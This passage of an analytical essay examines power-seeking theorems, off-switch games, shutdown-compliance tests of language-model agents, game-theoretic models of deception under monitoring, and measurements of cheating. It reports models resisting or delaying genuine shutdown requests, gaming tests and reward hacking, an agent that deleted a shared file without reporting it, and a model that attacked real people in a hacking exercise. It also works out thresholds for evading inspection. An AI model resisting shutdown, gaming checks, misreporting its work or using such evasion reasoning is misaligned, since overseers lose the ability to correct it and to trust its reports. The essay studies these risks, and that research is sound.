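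*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality. It covers any decision procedure with adjustable settings, such as a utility function. The procedure is retargetable from outcomes A to outcomes B if, whenever its settings make it favour A, some rearrangement of them makes it favour B. If *n* different rearrangements do this and never produce the same new settings twice, at least *n* times as many settings favour B as favour A. The proof matches each setting that favours A with *n* settings that favour B, and no two settings that favour A share a match.

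The example is the video game Pac-Man, cut down to one choice. A ghost kills the player immediately if he turns left, but if he turns right, he lives and can end up at a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to give these three outcomes utilities of 10, 5 and 0, and death is worth 10 in two of them, 5 in two and 0 in two. The table shows the chance of survival in each case.

| Rule of choice | Death worth 10 | Death worth 5 | Death worth 0 | Average |
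|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 0% | 100% | 100% | 66.7% |
| Logit choice, λ = 1 | 0.7% | 99.3% | nearly 100% | 66.7% |
| Logit choice, λ = 0.1 | 49.4% | 69.3% | 81.4% | 66.7% |
| Satisficer accepting anything worth at least 3 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 66.7% |
| Random choice | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Minimiser, which picks the worst outcome | 100% | 100% | 0% | 66.7% |

The maximiser survives under four of the six assignments. The satisficer picks at random among the outcomes it accepts, so it is certain to survive only when death is worth 0.

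The averages agree because, under each of these rules, the probability of choosing an outcome depends only on the utilities, not on which outcome has which utility. Suppose a rule assigns probability q₁₀ to the outcome worth 10, q₅ to the outcome worth 5 and q₀ to the outcome worth 0. Death has each value in a third of the assignments, so the average probability of choosing it is (q₁₀ + q₅ + q₀)/3. The three probabilities add up to 1, so the average is one-third for any such rule.

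The number of assignments that favour survival varies by model. For the maximiser and logit choice, four of the six favour survival and two favour death, while for random choice all six favour survival. Turner and Tadepalli's caption also gives a share of two-thirds for the satisficer, but by their own figures two assignments favour survival and four are ties. Their theorem still holds because no assignment favours death in that case.

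The fact that real systems fall short of optimal therefore doesn't answer the power-seeking argument. But the count establishes little, because an agent that picks its outcome by rolling a die also survives two-thirds of the time, and nobody would say that it seeks survival. The two agents behave differently when surviving carries a penalty. With a penalty of 3 units, the maximiser still chooses to survive in the same four assignments, and with a penalty of 11, it does so in none. The random chooser survives two-thirds of the time in both cases. Evidence that an agent seeks survival has to come from something like a change in its behaviour when the advantages or disadvantages of staying alive change.

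Even random choice, as the table defines it, takes competence, because the agent picks an outcome at random and then has to steer to it. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a random destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random. In the opening room of another game, Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five possible actions. If every action except climbing down the ladder leads to death, an agent that picks actions at random survives that step 20% of the time, no matter how many outcomes lie beyond it.

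Learning algorithms differ in the same way. DQN, a deep-learning method from 2015, doesn't learn to leave that first room whatever rewards its designers attach to the items in the game, so changing the rewards can't redirect it to outcomes outside. Go-Explore, a later method that explores much better, probably can be redirected. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve. If they are right, the theorem will cover systems once they are competent, long before they are optimal. It would then apply to the training process, with the reward as its setting. Turner and Tadepalli caution that a system trained on a reward need not end up aiming at that reward.

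### Objections to the theorems, and a narrower defence

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts the mathematics but disputes its use. An argument for catastrophe must show that many agents will pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Inferring that agents will pursue power because it is useful is not enough. Money would help most people with most of their aims, yet few of them rob banks, because they also care about other things.

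The theorems mainly concern shutdown. They suggest that a system that already has a harmful goal would avoid deactivation, but they leave open whether systems will have harmful goals. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Thorstad also challenges the counting argument by replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of states, called Dreamland, in which the agent can move freely but which it can never leave. Each state stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Then either a harmless fix exists, or a sophisticated agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, in which case the number of states does not predict its behaviour. The Pac-Man count has the same weakness. Splitting death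 into two outcomes, death with an even score and death with an odd one, lowers the average chance of survival from two-thirds to a half.

A defender can answer that the outcomes should be limited to those that training could make a system care about, and that training rewards differences in the world, not differences in the internal state of a switched-off machine. This is a fair answer, but it depends on a premise about training that has to come from outside the theorem.

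The most damaging objection to using the theorem as a forecast is that it considers ways of swapping rewards among outcomes, but training doesn't assign rewards at random. Someone who could help an old woman across the street could also rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of reassigning that person's values among the four outcomes favour a crime, but it doesn't follow that the person came close to committing one, because upbringing doesn't assign values at random either.

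Thorstad's evidence is weaker on the separate question of how tightly training constrains an AI system's goals. Part of it is a conversation in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, refused to consider giving everyone tumours to cure cancer faster. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) had already answered arguments of this kind by pointing out that a system may know what people want and still not act on it.

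In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), partly a response to Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Tarsney defends a smaller claim that assumes less about the environment. Tarsney's agent is an expected-utility maximiser whose utility function is drawn at random, with no outcome favoured over another. Its power is the range of lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes, that it can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first position widens the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power roughly would, the agent chooses it with probability 1 and will run some risk to get it. Survival usually gives the agent more power than destruction, because a running agent can always do nothing and so get whatever it would have got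 by being destroyed.

This result comes closer to describing the pursuit of power than a count of goals does, because it includes a willingness to run risks. It also depends more on the model of choice. If the stronger position is worth only 0.1 more, a logit chooser with λ = 1 takes it 52.5% of the time, whereas Tarsney's agent always takes it.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking of positions by power can predict every such choice. For example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 3 in 12, leaving the rest at 1 in 12 each. An agent that values nine outcomes at 1 and the other at 0 prefers the first position, which has an expected value of 1, compared with 0.92 for the second.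 An agent that values only one outcome prefers the second position, which has an expected value of 0.25, compared with 0.11 for the first. Predicting which position an agent will prefer therefore requires knowing something about its goals.

The prediction is firmer for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, since such power is close to ideal for any utility function. Tarsney thinks the argument may have little predictive value in a world of many competitors, where no agent can hope for that much power. Tarsney also does not claim that training gives AI systems random goals. Anyone who relies on this version therefore has to argue separately that the system will be able to gain decisive power, and that its choices will be close enough to maximising for the advantage of power to affect what it does.

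### Plans, mistakes and rivals

Gaining power usually takes a long plan, and limits on the agent matter most in long plans. A plan of 100 steps, each done right 99% of the time, succeeds 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37% of the time. If the agent notices and repairs nine errors out of ten, only 0.1% of steps go wrong for good, and the plan succeeds 90% of the time. An agent that repairs nothing has the same chance of succeeding at least once if it can make five independent attempts. A plan to evade overseers may not allow five attempts, because the first failure alerts them. High error rates therefore protect most against plans in which mistakes are hard to undo and easy for people to see.

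An agent that knows its own error rate will take it into account. If success is worth 10, failure 0 and leaving things alone 5, an expected-value maximiser tries the plan when its chance of success is 90% and leaves things alone when it is 37%.

That calculation assumes a fixed error rate, but under quantal response, errors become rarer as the stakes rise. A logit chooser that gets a step right 99% of the time has odds of 99 to 1. Doubling the stakes of every step squares the odds, to 9,801 to 1, and raises the chance of completing all 100 steps from 37% to 99%. If an AI system's errors follow this rule, then, as with a resource-rational agent, frequent errors on routine work are only weak evidence that it would fail at a high-stakes plan. If the errors have causes that the stakes don't affect, such as a misread file, the chance stays at 37%. A later section covers measurements of error on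 long tasks, which help to distinguish these cases.

Under resource rationality, an agent may have to spend effort on planning to survive. Suppose that working out an escape from the ghost takes effort that subtracts 6 from the value of surviving. The agent then survives only in the two assignments where death is worth 0. If the effort subtracted more than 10, the agent would never try to escape. The theorem's count no longer applies, because the effort lowers the value of surviving but not of dying.

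An agent with limited computing power is especially likely to miss distant benefits. With five options at each step, there are 3,125 five-step plans and nearly 10 million ten-step plans, so an agent that can search only five steps ahead won't discover what a resource could do for it at the tenth. This limit doesn't make the agent safe, because it may have learned to seek resources during training. If it did better on training tasks when it had spare computing time, it can acquire a habit of securing computing time, which it can follow with hardly any planning. It would then gather resources in situations that resemble its training, but its behaviour elsewhere would be harder to predict than a maximiser's.

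When others want the same resources, the agent's choice also depends on what it expects them to do. Suppose two AI systems draw on one pool of computing time. If they share it, each gets 6. If one seizes the pool, it gets 5 after losses from the seizure, and the other gets nothing. If both try to seize it, each gets 2. Seizing is then the better choice for a system only if it thinks the chance that the other will try to seize the pool is above one-third.

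If the level-0 system chooses at random, level 1 expects 3.5 from seizing and 3 from sharing, so it seizes. Level 2 expects this and seizes as well, and so does every higher level. But if level 0 takes only what its task requires, level 1 shares, and so does every higher level. Both patterns are Nash equilibria, and further reasoning doesn't move the systems from one to the other, so the forecast depends entirely on the assumption about level 0. The example also shows that a system with no unusual appetite for resources can seize them just because it expects its rival to seize them first.

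Power isn't always scarce in this way. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any toppings another suggested, so each of them has complete power over the order. One agent's power comes at another's expense when they want different things and neither will give way.

### Deferring to a human who makes mistakes

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models whether an AI that wants only what its overseer wants would accept shutdown. The AI is considering an action but doesn't know whether it would benefit the human. It can act immediately, bypassing the human, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also wait and let the human, who knows the action's value, either allow the action or switch the AI off.

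Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. Waiting for a human who never makes mistakes yields 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The AI does better with an off switch than without one, so it leaves the switch alone.

If the human instead chooses by the logit rule with λ = 0.1, they make the right choice with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%, because the payoffs from allowing and stopping the action always differ by 10. Waiting then yields 0.8 × 0.73 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.27 × 10 = 5.3. This is less than the 6 the AI gets by acting immediately, so it stops asking.

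When gains and losses are of equal size, waiting is better than acting exactly when *q*, the probability that the human judges the action correctly, is greater than *p*, the AI's confidence that the action is good. This is because acting yields 10(2p − 1) and waiting yields 10(p + q − 1). The AI therefore defers only when it trusts the human's judgement more than its own. For *q* to exceed *p*, the human needs a precision above about 0.14 at *p* = 0.8 and about 0.29 at *p* = 0.95. An AI that grows more confident will ask less often, even though its goals haven't changed.

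The choice of model for the human matters as much here as the choice for the AI. If both payoffs are ten times larger, a logit human is right more than 99.99% of the time and the AI goes back to asking. A human who is wrong about a quarter of the time because of tiredness or poor information doesn't become more accurate as the stakes rise, so the AI keeps bypassing that person even on very important decisions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) includes a third kind of human, who always picks the worse option when irrational (*q* = 0). Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon object in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) that this is a strange picture of irrationality, and use random errors instead.

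In their version, the human first sends the AI a set of noisy preferences, from which the AI estimates what the human values. They prove that deferring to a human who makes random errors is never the best choice for an AI that is certain of those values. If the AI is uncertain, deferring can be best, depending on how uncertain it is and how noisy the human is. They also ran 1,000 simulations with AIs of limited computing ability. The method that needed the least computation kept only a single best estimate of the human's values, so an AI that used it had no reason to defer and never did. The three methods that kept some record of uncertainty all led the AI to defer in some cases, with only small differences between them.

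Asking can also lose value through delay. In the example with the perfect human, waiting is worth 2 more than acting, so a delay that lost more than 2 would make acting the better choice.

A logit AI sometimes takes options that a maximiser never would. With λ = 1, it waits for the error-prone human about a third of the time and bypasses the perfect human about 12% of the time.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that an AI can have reason to disable its off switch even when both it and the human are fully rational, if each sees only part of the situation. Suppose the AI has evidence that an action is worth +10, while the human lacks that evidence and puts the chance of +10 at 40% and of −10 at 60%. The human sensibly presses the switch, so waiting yields 0 and acting yields 10.

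All these versions give the AI the human's utility function. If the AI instead had a different goal and cared only about carrying out the action, the human's judgement would have no value to it, so it would have no reason to wait.

### Shutdown requests to language-model agents

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when somebody asks them to stop. (Thornley, the critic of coherence arguments, is a co-author.) Each test cut off a recording of an agent at work, inserted a shutdown request and recorded how a model responded. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check the request's digital signature to see whether it came from the trusted operator. The 63,000 tests covered seven models, six wordings of the request and ten cut-off points in each of 150 recordings per model. The recordings came in equal numbers from SWE-bench Verified (fixing software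 bugs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real developers' sessions with coding agents).

Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified, 1.4% on SWE-chat and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model, failed in 11.7% of tests on Terminal-Bench 2 but only 0.9% on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 failed in at most 0.3% of tests on each benchmark.

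These rates are far lower than we would expect if goals were drawn at random. They fit Thorstad's point that training doesn't shuffle a system's values, since developers train models to follow instructions. But the tests cover only goals given in the model's instructions. A model that picked up another goal in training might resist more.

Some of the non-compliance reflects doubt about who sent the request. On Terminal-Bench 2, 39% of non-compliant responses called the request suspicious. In earlier runs without signatures or a named operator, Fable 5's non-compliance rate on that benchmark was 23.0%, compared with 0% in the main tests, and Qwen's was 47.5%. A model that ignores a request it thinks is fake isn't holding on to power, and stopping for anyone who asks is also a fault. Biyani and colleagues hid fake shutdown requests in files and query results that the agents read while working.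 Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none. Deferring makes sense only if the request comes from the right person, and the off-switch game assumes that it does.

Doubt about whether the request was genuine can't explain all the non-compliance, because some models checked the signature, confirmed that the request was genuine and still didn't stop. These cases made up 61% of non-compliance on SWE-chat, or a little under 1% of all tests there, and smaller shares on the two benchmarks. The 61% figure needs care, because in 18.5% of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses that the researchers classified by reason, the model agreed to stop but gave its answer in the form reserved for postponing.

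A wish to finish the task fits several patterns. In 12% to 26% of non-compliant responses, depending on the collection, the model put the task ahead of the request. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose from 1.6% near the start of the recordings to 6.1% near the end, when less work remained. In all three collections, non-compliance was lowest when the message announced that the team had cancelled the task, which removes the point of finishing. A drive to stay in operation for its own sake would not predict that difference. However, the cancellation message also left out the order to terminate that most other wordings contained, which may also explain the difference.

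Many failures look more like habit or inattention. On SWE-bench Verified, 52% of non-compliant responses gave no justification. In the runs without signatures, the agent carried on working in 77% of these responses, without stopping, postponing or refusing. Models sometimes also misread the request. Kimi K3 was warned that it had used 95% of its token budget and told to stop, and it took this as a reason to hurry. Quantal response would predict fewer failures when more depends on stopping, but the six wordings don't vary this in a controlled way. A model's stated reasons also don't settle what caused its behaviour.

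The models may have recognised that they were being tested. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. With the shutdown exchange included, the average was 0.95 for SWE-bench Verified, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench 2 and 0.79 for SWE-chat. The same two models gave transcripts from actual use a similar average, 0.81. If the models behaved well mainly because they thought they were being tested, one would expect more resistance on SWE-chat. Qwen and Kimi resisted more on SWE-chat than on SWE-bench Verified, but DeepSeek resisted less and the other four models did not resist at all. The collections used different interfaces and scoring rules, so this is weak evidence either way.

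The tests begin when the request arrives, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending one would score as fully compliant. The power-seeking argument gives most reason to fear this kind of manipulation. The agent also has nothing to accumulate in these tests, so they cannot show whether it would gather resources. A direct test of that would let agents acquire spare computing time or extra permissions by giving up some progress on their task, and would vary both how much progress they lose and how useful the acquisitions are.

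## Rerunning a deception argument under each model

An AI system may obey a shutdown request because it accepts its operator's authority, or because it expects its developers to retrain it if it refuses. It behaves the same either way while someone is watching. According to the deception argument, a capable system whose goals differ from the intended ones will have the second motive and behave well until its developers have deployed it and can no longer correct it. Alignment researchers call this deceptive alignment.

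The argument requires the system to have a goal that extends beyond its current task, because a system that cares only about that task gains nothing by avoiding retraining. The system must also know that developers retrain models that misbehave, and be able to tell, at least roughly, when they are watching. It has to work out that behaving well now serves its goal later. Then it has to maintain the pretense, which includes keeping the plan out of any reasoning its overseers can read. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview, covers some of these abilities under separate headings, including opaque reasoning, secret keeping, and careful and decisive action.

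The remedy for a harmful falsehood depends on whether it is a strategy or an error. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call it misalignment when a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and a mistake when the system doesn't know that its output will cause such harm. They expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to deal with most mistakes, since no adversary is involved. For a misaligned system, they recommend the same precautions as for an untrusted insider. The four models of choice predict different behavior from such an insider.

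### One choice between honesty and deception

Suppose that honesty pays the system 1, deception pays 10 if nobody detects it, and deception costs the system 20 if the overseer does detect it. With a detection probability of *d*, deceiving pays 10(1 − d) − 20d = 10 − 30d on average. That is more than 1 only when *d* is below 0.3. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, give the general formula for this threshold:

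d* = (S − H) / (S − F)

Here S is the payoff from successful deception, H the payoff from honesty and F the payoff from failed deception, so the example gives 9/30. The table shows how often each kind of system deceives. Its last column is for a resource-rational system that must spend effort worth 7 to keep a false story consistent.

| Detection probability | Average payoff from deceiving | Maximiser | Logit, λ = 1 | Logit, λ = 0.2 | Resource-rational, effort of 7 |
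|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.5 | 100% | 99.9% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 7 | 100% | 99.8% | 77% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 100% | 82% | 57% | 0% |
| 0.35 | −0.5 | 0% | 18% | 43% | 0% |
| 0.5 | −5 | 0% | 0.2% | 23% | 0% |
| 1 | −20 | 0% | nearly 0% | 1.5% | 0% |

Raising *d* from 0.29 to 0.31 stops a maximiser from deceiving at all, and further increases have no effect. The same step lowers the deception rate of a logit chooser with λ = 1 only from 57% to 43%, and keeping that rate below 1% requires a detection probability a little over 0.45. With λ = 0.2, no amount of detection meets the 1% target, because the system would still deceive 1.5% of the time even if the overseer caught every attempt. Doubling the penalty to 40 does help, cutting this noisier system's rate at *d* = 0.35 from 43% to 15%. An overseer who provides only enough monitoring to deter a maximiser therefore leaves no margin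 for noise.

Now suppose the overseer detects deception with probability 0.5 in tests and 0.1 in ordinary use, and the system can tell the two apart. A maximiser with unwanted goals passes every test and then deceives on every real task. The logit chooser with λ = 0.2 deceives in 23% of tests and the overseer catches half of those attempts, so the chance that 50 tests detect no deception is only 0.2%. With λ = 1, that chance is 94%.

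An evaluator might start with even odds that the system is honest or a deceiver of one of these kinds. After 50 clean tests, the probability of a deceiver falls to 0.2% if the deceiver would be the noisy one and to 48% if it would have λ = 1, but stays at 50% if it would be a maximiser. The maximiser is therefore the hardest of these deceivers to expose, although it is the easiest to deter. A cautious analyst has to assume low precision when deciding how much monitoring to use, and high precision when deciding how much to trust a clean test record. Bluffing rates in signalling games, which a later section covers, give some idea of how noisy language models are when they lie.

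### An overseer who also reasons

So far *d* has been fixed, but an overseer decides where to look. Suppose an inspection lowers the overseer's payoff by 2, always exposes a deception, and prevents a loss of 10 when it does. Inspecting is worthwhile only if the chance of deception is above 0.2. The AI's payoffs are unchanged, so it deceives only if it thinks the chance of inspection is below 0.3. At level 0, both players choose at random. At each higher level, a player chooses the best response to the other player one level down.

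| Level | AI | Overseer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | random | random |
| 1 | complies | inspects |
| 2 | complies | does not inspect |
| 3 | deceives | does not inspect |
| 4 | deceives | inspects |
| 5 | complies | inspects |

The AI complies at levels 1 and 2 and deceives at levels 3 and 4. Level 5 is the same as level 1, so the pattern repeats every four levels. If level 0 is instead an obedient AI and an overseer who never inspects, the AI deceives at levels 1 and 2 and complies at levels 3 and 4.

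A system therefore doesn't become steadily more or less deceptive as it reasons more deeply about the overseer. An evaluator can learn nothing from a clean record at level 2 about how a successor at level 3 will behave, even if the successor has the same goals. A deceiver at level 3 succeeds against an overseer at level 2 or 3 but fails against one at level 4. To apply these results, an analyst would need to know how deeply language models reason about other players, which a later section covers.

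In the only Nash equilibrium, both sides randomize. The overseer inspects 30% of the time, which leaves the AI indifferent, and the AI deceives 20% of the time, which leaves the overseer indifferent. If the AI's penalty doubles, the overseer inspects only 18% of the time and the AI still deceives 20% of the time. Halving the cost of an inspection halves the rate of deception. Raising penalties works well in the fixed-*d* game, but that advice fails when the overseer responds by inspecting less.

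An overseer can escape the cycle by committing in advance to inspect a random share of tasks. If the share is 31% and the AI knows it, a maximiser always complies, and the overseer loses 0.62 per task to inspections. This result depends on the AI choosing its best response exactly. Under the same policy, a logit chooser with λ = 1 deceives 43% of the time, and the overseer's total loss from inspections and undetected deceptions rises to about 3.6 per task. Against that system, the best share to inspect is about 45%, which gives a total loss of 0.96. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao et al., 2026) surveys research that treats alignment as a game. Much of that research aims at a Nash equilibrium, and the standard formulation in which one player commits first assumes that the follower best-responds, which is also the assumption behind the 0.62 figure.

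### The effort of keeping up a false story

A system that lies may have to tell further lies to support the first. If keeping the story consistent takes effort worth 7, deceiving nets 3 − 30d, and the threshold drops from 0.3 to about 0.07. The resource-rational system is then honest at a detection probability of 0.1, where the maximiser always deceives.

This gives the overseer another option besides better detection and harsher punishment. Suppose that staying consistent reduces the system's gain from deception by 1 for each follow-up question. Five questions lower the threshold to 0.13, and after nine, the system no longer gains from deception even if the chance of detection is tiny. Asking the same thing in different ways can therefore deter a system even when the overseer would seldom recognise a wrong answer.

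The protection lasts only while deception takes a lot of effort. A system that had learned a habit of concealment in training would need little effort to conceal something each time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. If that makes concealment easier, a system could go from honest to deceptive with no change in its goals or in the overseer's vigilance.

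Higher stakes have the same effect. If we multiply all the payoffs by ten and leave the effort at 7, the threshold rises to 0.28. The system that was honest at a detection probability of 0.1 now deceives. At the lower stakes, it was honest because lying wasn't worth the effort.

### Deception based on a false belief

In the calculations with a fixed detection probability, the system knew that probability. Xu and colleagues drop this assumption. They use Berk-Nash rationalizability, a concept from economics that describes the long-run behaviour of an agent that learns from experience but may be unable to represent the world as it is. The agent in their deception model can consider only detection probabilities within a fixed range. It settles on the value in that range that best fits the results of its own attempts, then maximises expected utility given that belief.

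Under the payoffs above, an agent that can't believe in a detection probability higher than 0.2 keeps deceiving even when the true figure is 0.6. As the overseer catches its attempts, the agent's estimate moves to 0.2, the highest it can hold. At that estimate it expects a payoff of 4 from deceiving, but it actually loses 8 per attempt on average. An agent that can only believe in probabilities above 0.3 never deceives, so it never finds out if detection is rare. If an agent can believe in probabilities on both sides of 0.3, honesty can last, because an honest agent gathers no evidence about how often deception fails, but the theory doesn't rule out a return to deception.

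Xu and colleagues conclude that deception depends on what the agent can believe, not on the size of the penalty or the real risk. Their theorem supports this for the real risk, within limits, but not for the penalty, because the threshold depends on the penalty. In the example, doubling the penalty to 40 lowers the threshold to 0.18. The agent still believes that the detection probability is 0.2, but it now expects to gain nothing from deceiving, so it stops.

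They tested the theory on six models, including DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GPT-5 Nano, in a game about exploiting a security flaw. The reward was 10 for honesty, 100 for successful deception and −100 for failed deception, so the threshold detection probability was 0.45. They varied the true detection probability from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and used system prompts to set the range of beliefs. Each game lasted 50 steps, and the model could see only the ten most recent.

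Models given the overconfident prompt (a range of 0 to 0.1) deceived almost every time, even when detection was certain, while those given the pessimistic prompt (0.9 to 1) almost never did, even when detection was impossible. With a range of 0.1 to 0.6, models deceived less as the real risk rose, but often still deceived when it was above the threshold.

The two extreme results may reflect obedience more than belief. A model told in its system prompt that the risk is negligible may act as though it were, as it would play any other role, and this is little evidence of how a model comes to hold such a belief in ordinary use. The middle result is also ambiguous. A logit chooser's deception also declines gradually and continues past the threshold, so the average rates can't distinguish indeterminate beliefs from noise. The ten-step window matters too, because ten honest steps were enough to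 push every failure out of the agent's view. An agent that remembered everything would eventually learn from its failures to stop deceiving, if the true risk were above the threshold and within the agent's range.

Xu and colleagues also assume that the agent never doubts its range. A person who was sure that at most 20% of attempts fail, and then saw 60% fail, would suspect that the range was wrong. An analyst who uses this model for a highly capable system has to explain why the system couldn't do the same.

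A security incident in July 2026 is a harder test of the false-belief account. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking exercise on a simulated network and left the model's internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts 9 of 43 runs in which the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. In the worst of them, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

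Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. If that belief drove its behaviour, it should have held back whenever it thought the people were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) checked this in simulated replications. The model gave invalid justifications for thinking its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar but weaker results. Anthropic reports, based on studies of Mythos 5's internal workings, that the model is aware that its reckless actions are transgressive while it carries them out.

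In the theory, action follows from belief. Here the belief looks more like an excuse for something the model was going to do anyway, so correcting it might change the excuse but not the behaviour. Anthropic's own testing produced a better candidate for the false-belief account. In Anthropic's report of four other incidents, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had put it online.

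### Whether cheating follows incentives

Most measurements concern cheating, not deceptive alignment. An agent that fakes a result to finish its task may have no goal beyond the task. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* quotes Anthropic as "fairly confident" that Mythos Preview's rule-breaking was an attempt to solve the user's problem by unwanted means, not to pursue a hidden goal. Measurements of cheating can still test one premise of the argument, that models respond to what they stand to gain and to the chance that someone will object.

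Cheating is common. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports it in all of the institute's capability evaluations, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes attempts by all five models in AISI's cybersecurity tests. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, recounts an experiment in which Palisade Research told OpenAI's o3 to win at chess against a program it couldn't beat. The model hacked the game in 88% of runs and won none fairly. This is consistent with o3 responding to incentives, but it had no chance of winning fairly, so the figure doesn't show how often it would cheat if it had one.

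Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, changed the apparent incentives one at a time. Coding agents received problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. When a shared record showed a teammate's cheat with the label "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work.

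When a cheat is accepted, that is evidence that cheating goes unpunished, and a modest change in the estimated risk of detection could produce a jump of this size. In the deception game, a logit chooser with λ = 1 deceives 7% of the time if it believes the detection probability is 0.386, and 94% of the time if it believes the probability is 0.208. Vaid's agents could learn the risk by watching others, whereas Xu and colleagues' agents could learn it only from their own attempts. This is a problem for Xu and colleagues' proposal to keep AI systems honest by making them pessimistic about escaping detection, because one teammate's success might undo that pessimism.

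Several of Vaid's other results fit the incentive account. With no example to copy, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who were not told this. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a line about an audit reversing the acceptance. Agents also cheated more after seeing six honest teammates fail (14%, compared with none when the record was empty), as expected if the failures made honesty look less rewarding.

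The effect of rejection is harder to explain this way. In one experiment an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who saw those cheats in the record went on to cheat. If agents were only estimating their chance of success, a record full of rejections should have brought the rate below the 7% seen among agents working alone. Vaid suggests that the record also shows agents how to cheat. This is consistent with resource rationality, since adapting a known trick takes less effort than inventing one. But showing lone agents a working cheat, with no label or author, raised the number who cheated only from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Imitation of the group may explain some of the remaining increase, and none of the four models includes imitation.

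Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on new problems, though mostly within the same conversation. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. The models' weights never changed, so a developer who tested each model alone would have missed nearly all of this effect.

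Incentives don't explain the differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 read the same record as the models that cheated, but it never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. The agents also faced no real penalty, and their cheats were in a record that every teammate could open, so the experiments measure willingness to break a rule more than willingness to hide having broken it.

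Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of an AI security company's tests, shows equally wide differences between models on tasks given to a single agent. Its cheating rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store, deleted a file another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

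An average like this doesn't show which model of rationality fits the agent. A 4% rate could mean that the agent always cheats in one scenario out of 25 and never in the others, as a maximiser would if cheating were its best option in only that scenario. It could also mean that the agent cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario, as a noisy chooser might. Faisal says that Gray Swan runs each variant five times, so results for each scenario could help to distinguish these two cases.

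A low rate in one setting also doesn't guarantee a low rate elsewhere. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of Gray Swan's best performer, attempted supply-chain attacks more often than two older OpenAI models. OpenAI may have fixed this by version 6.2, or the two tests may measure different things.

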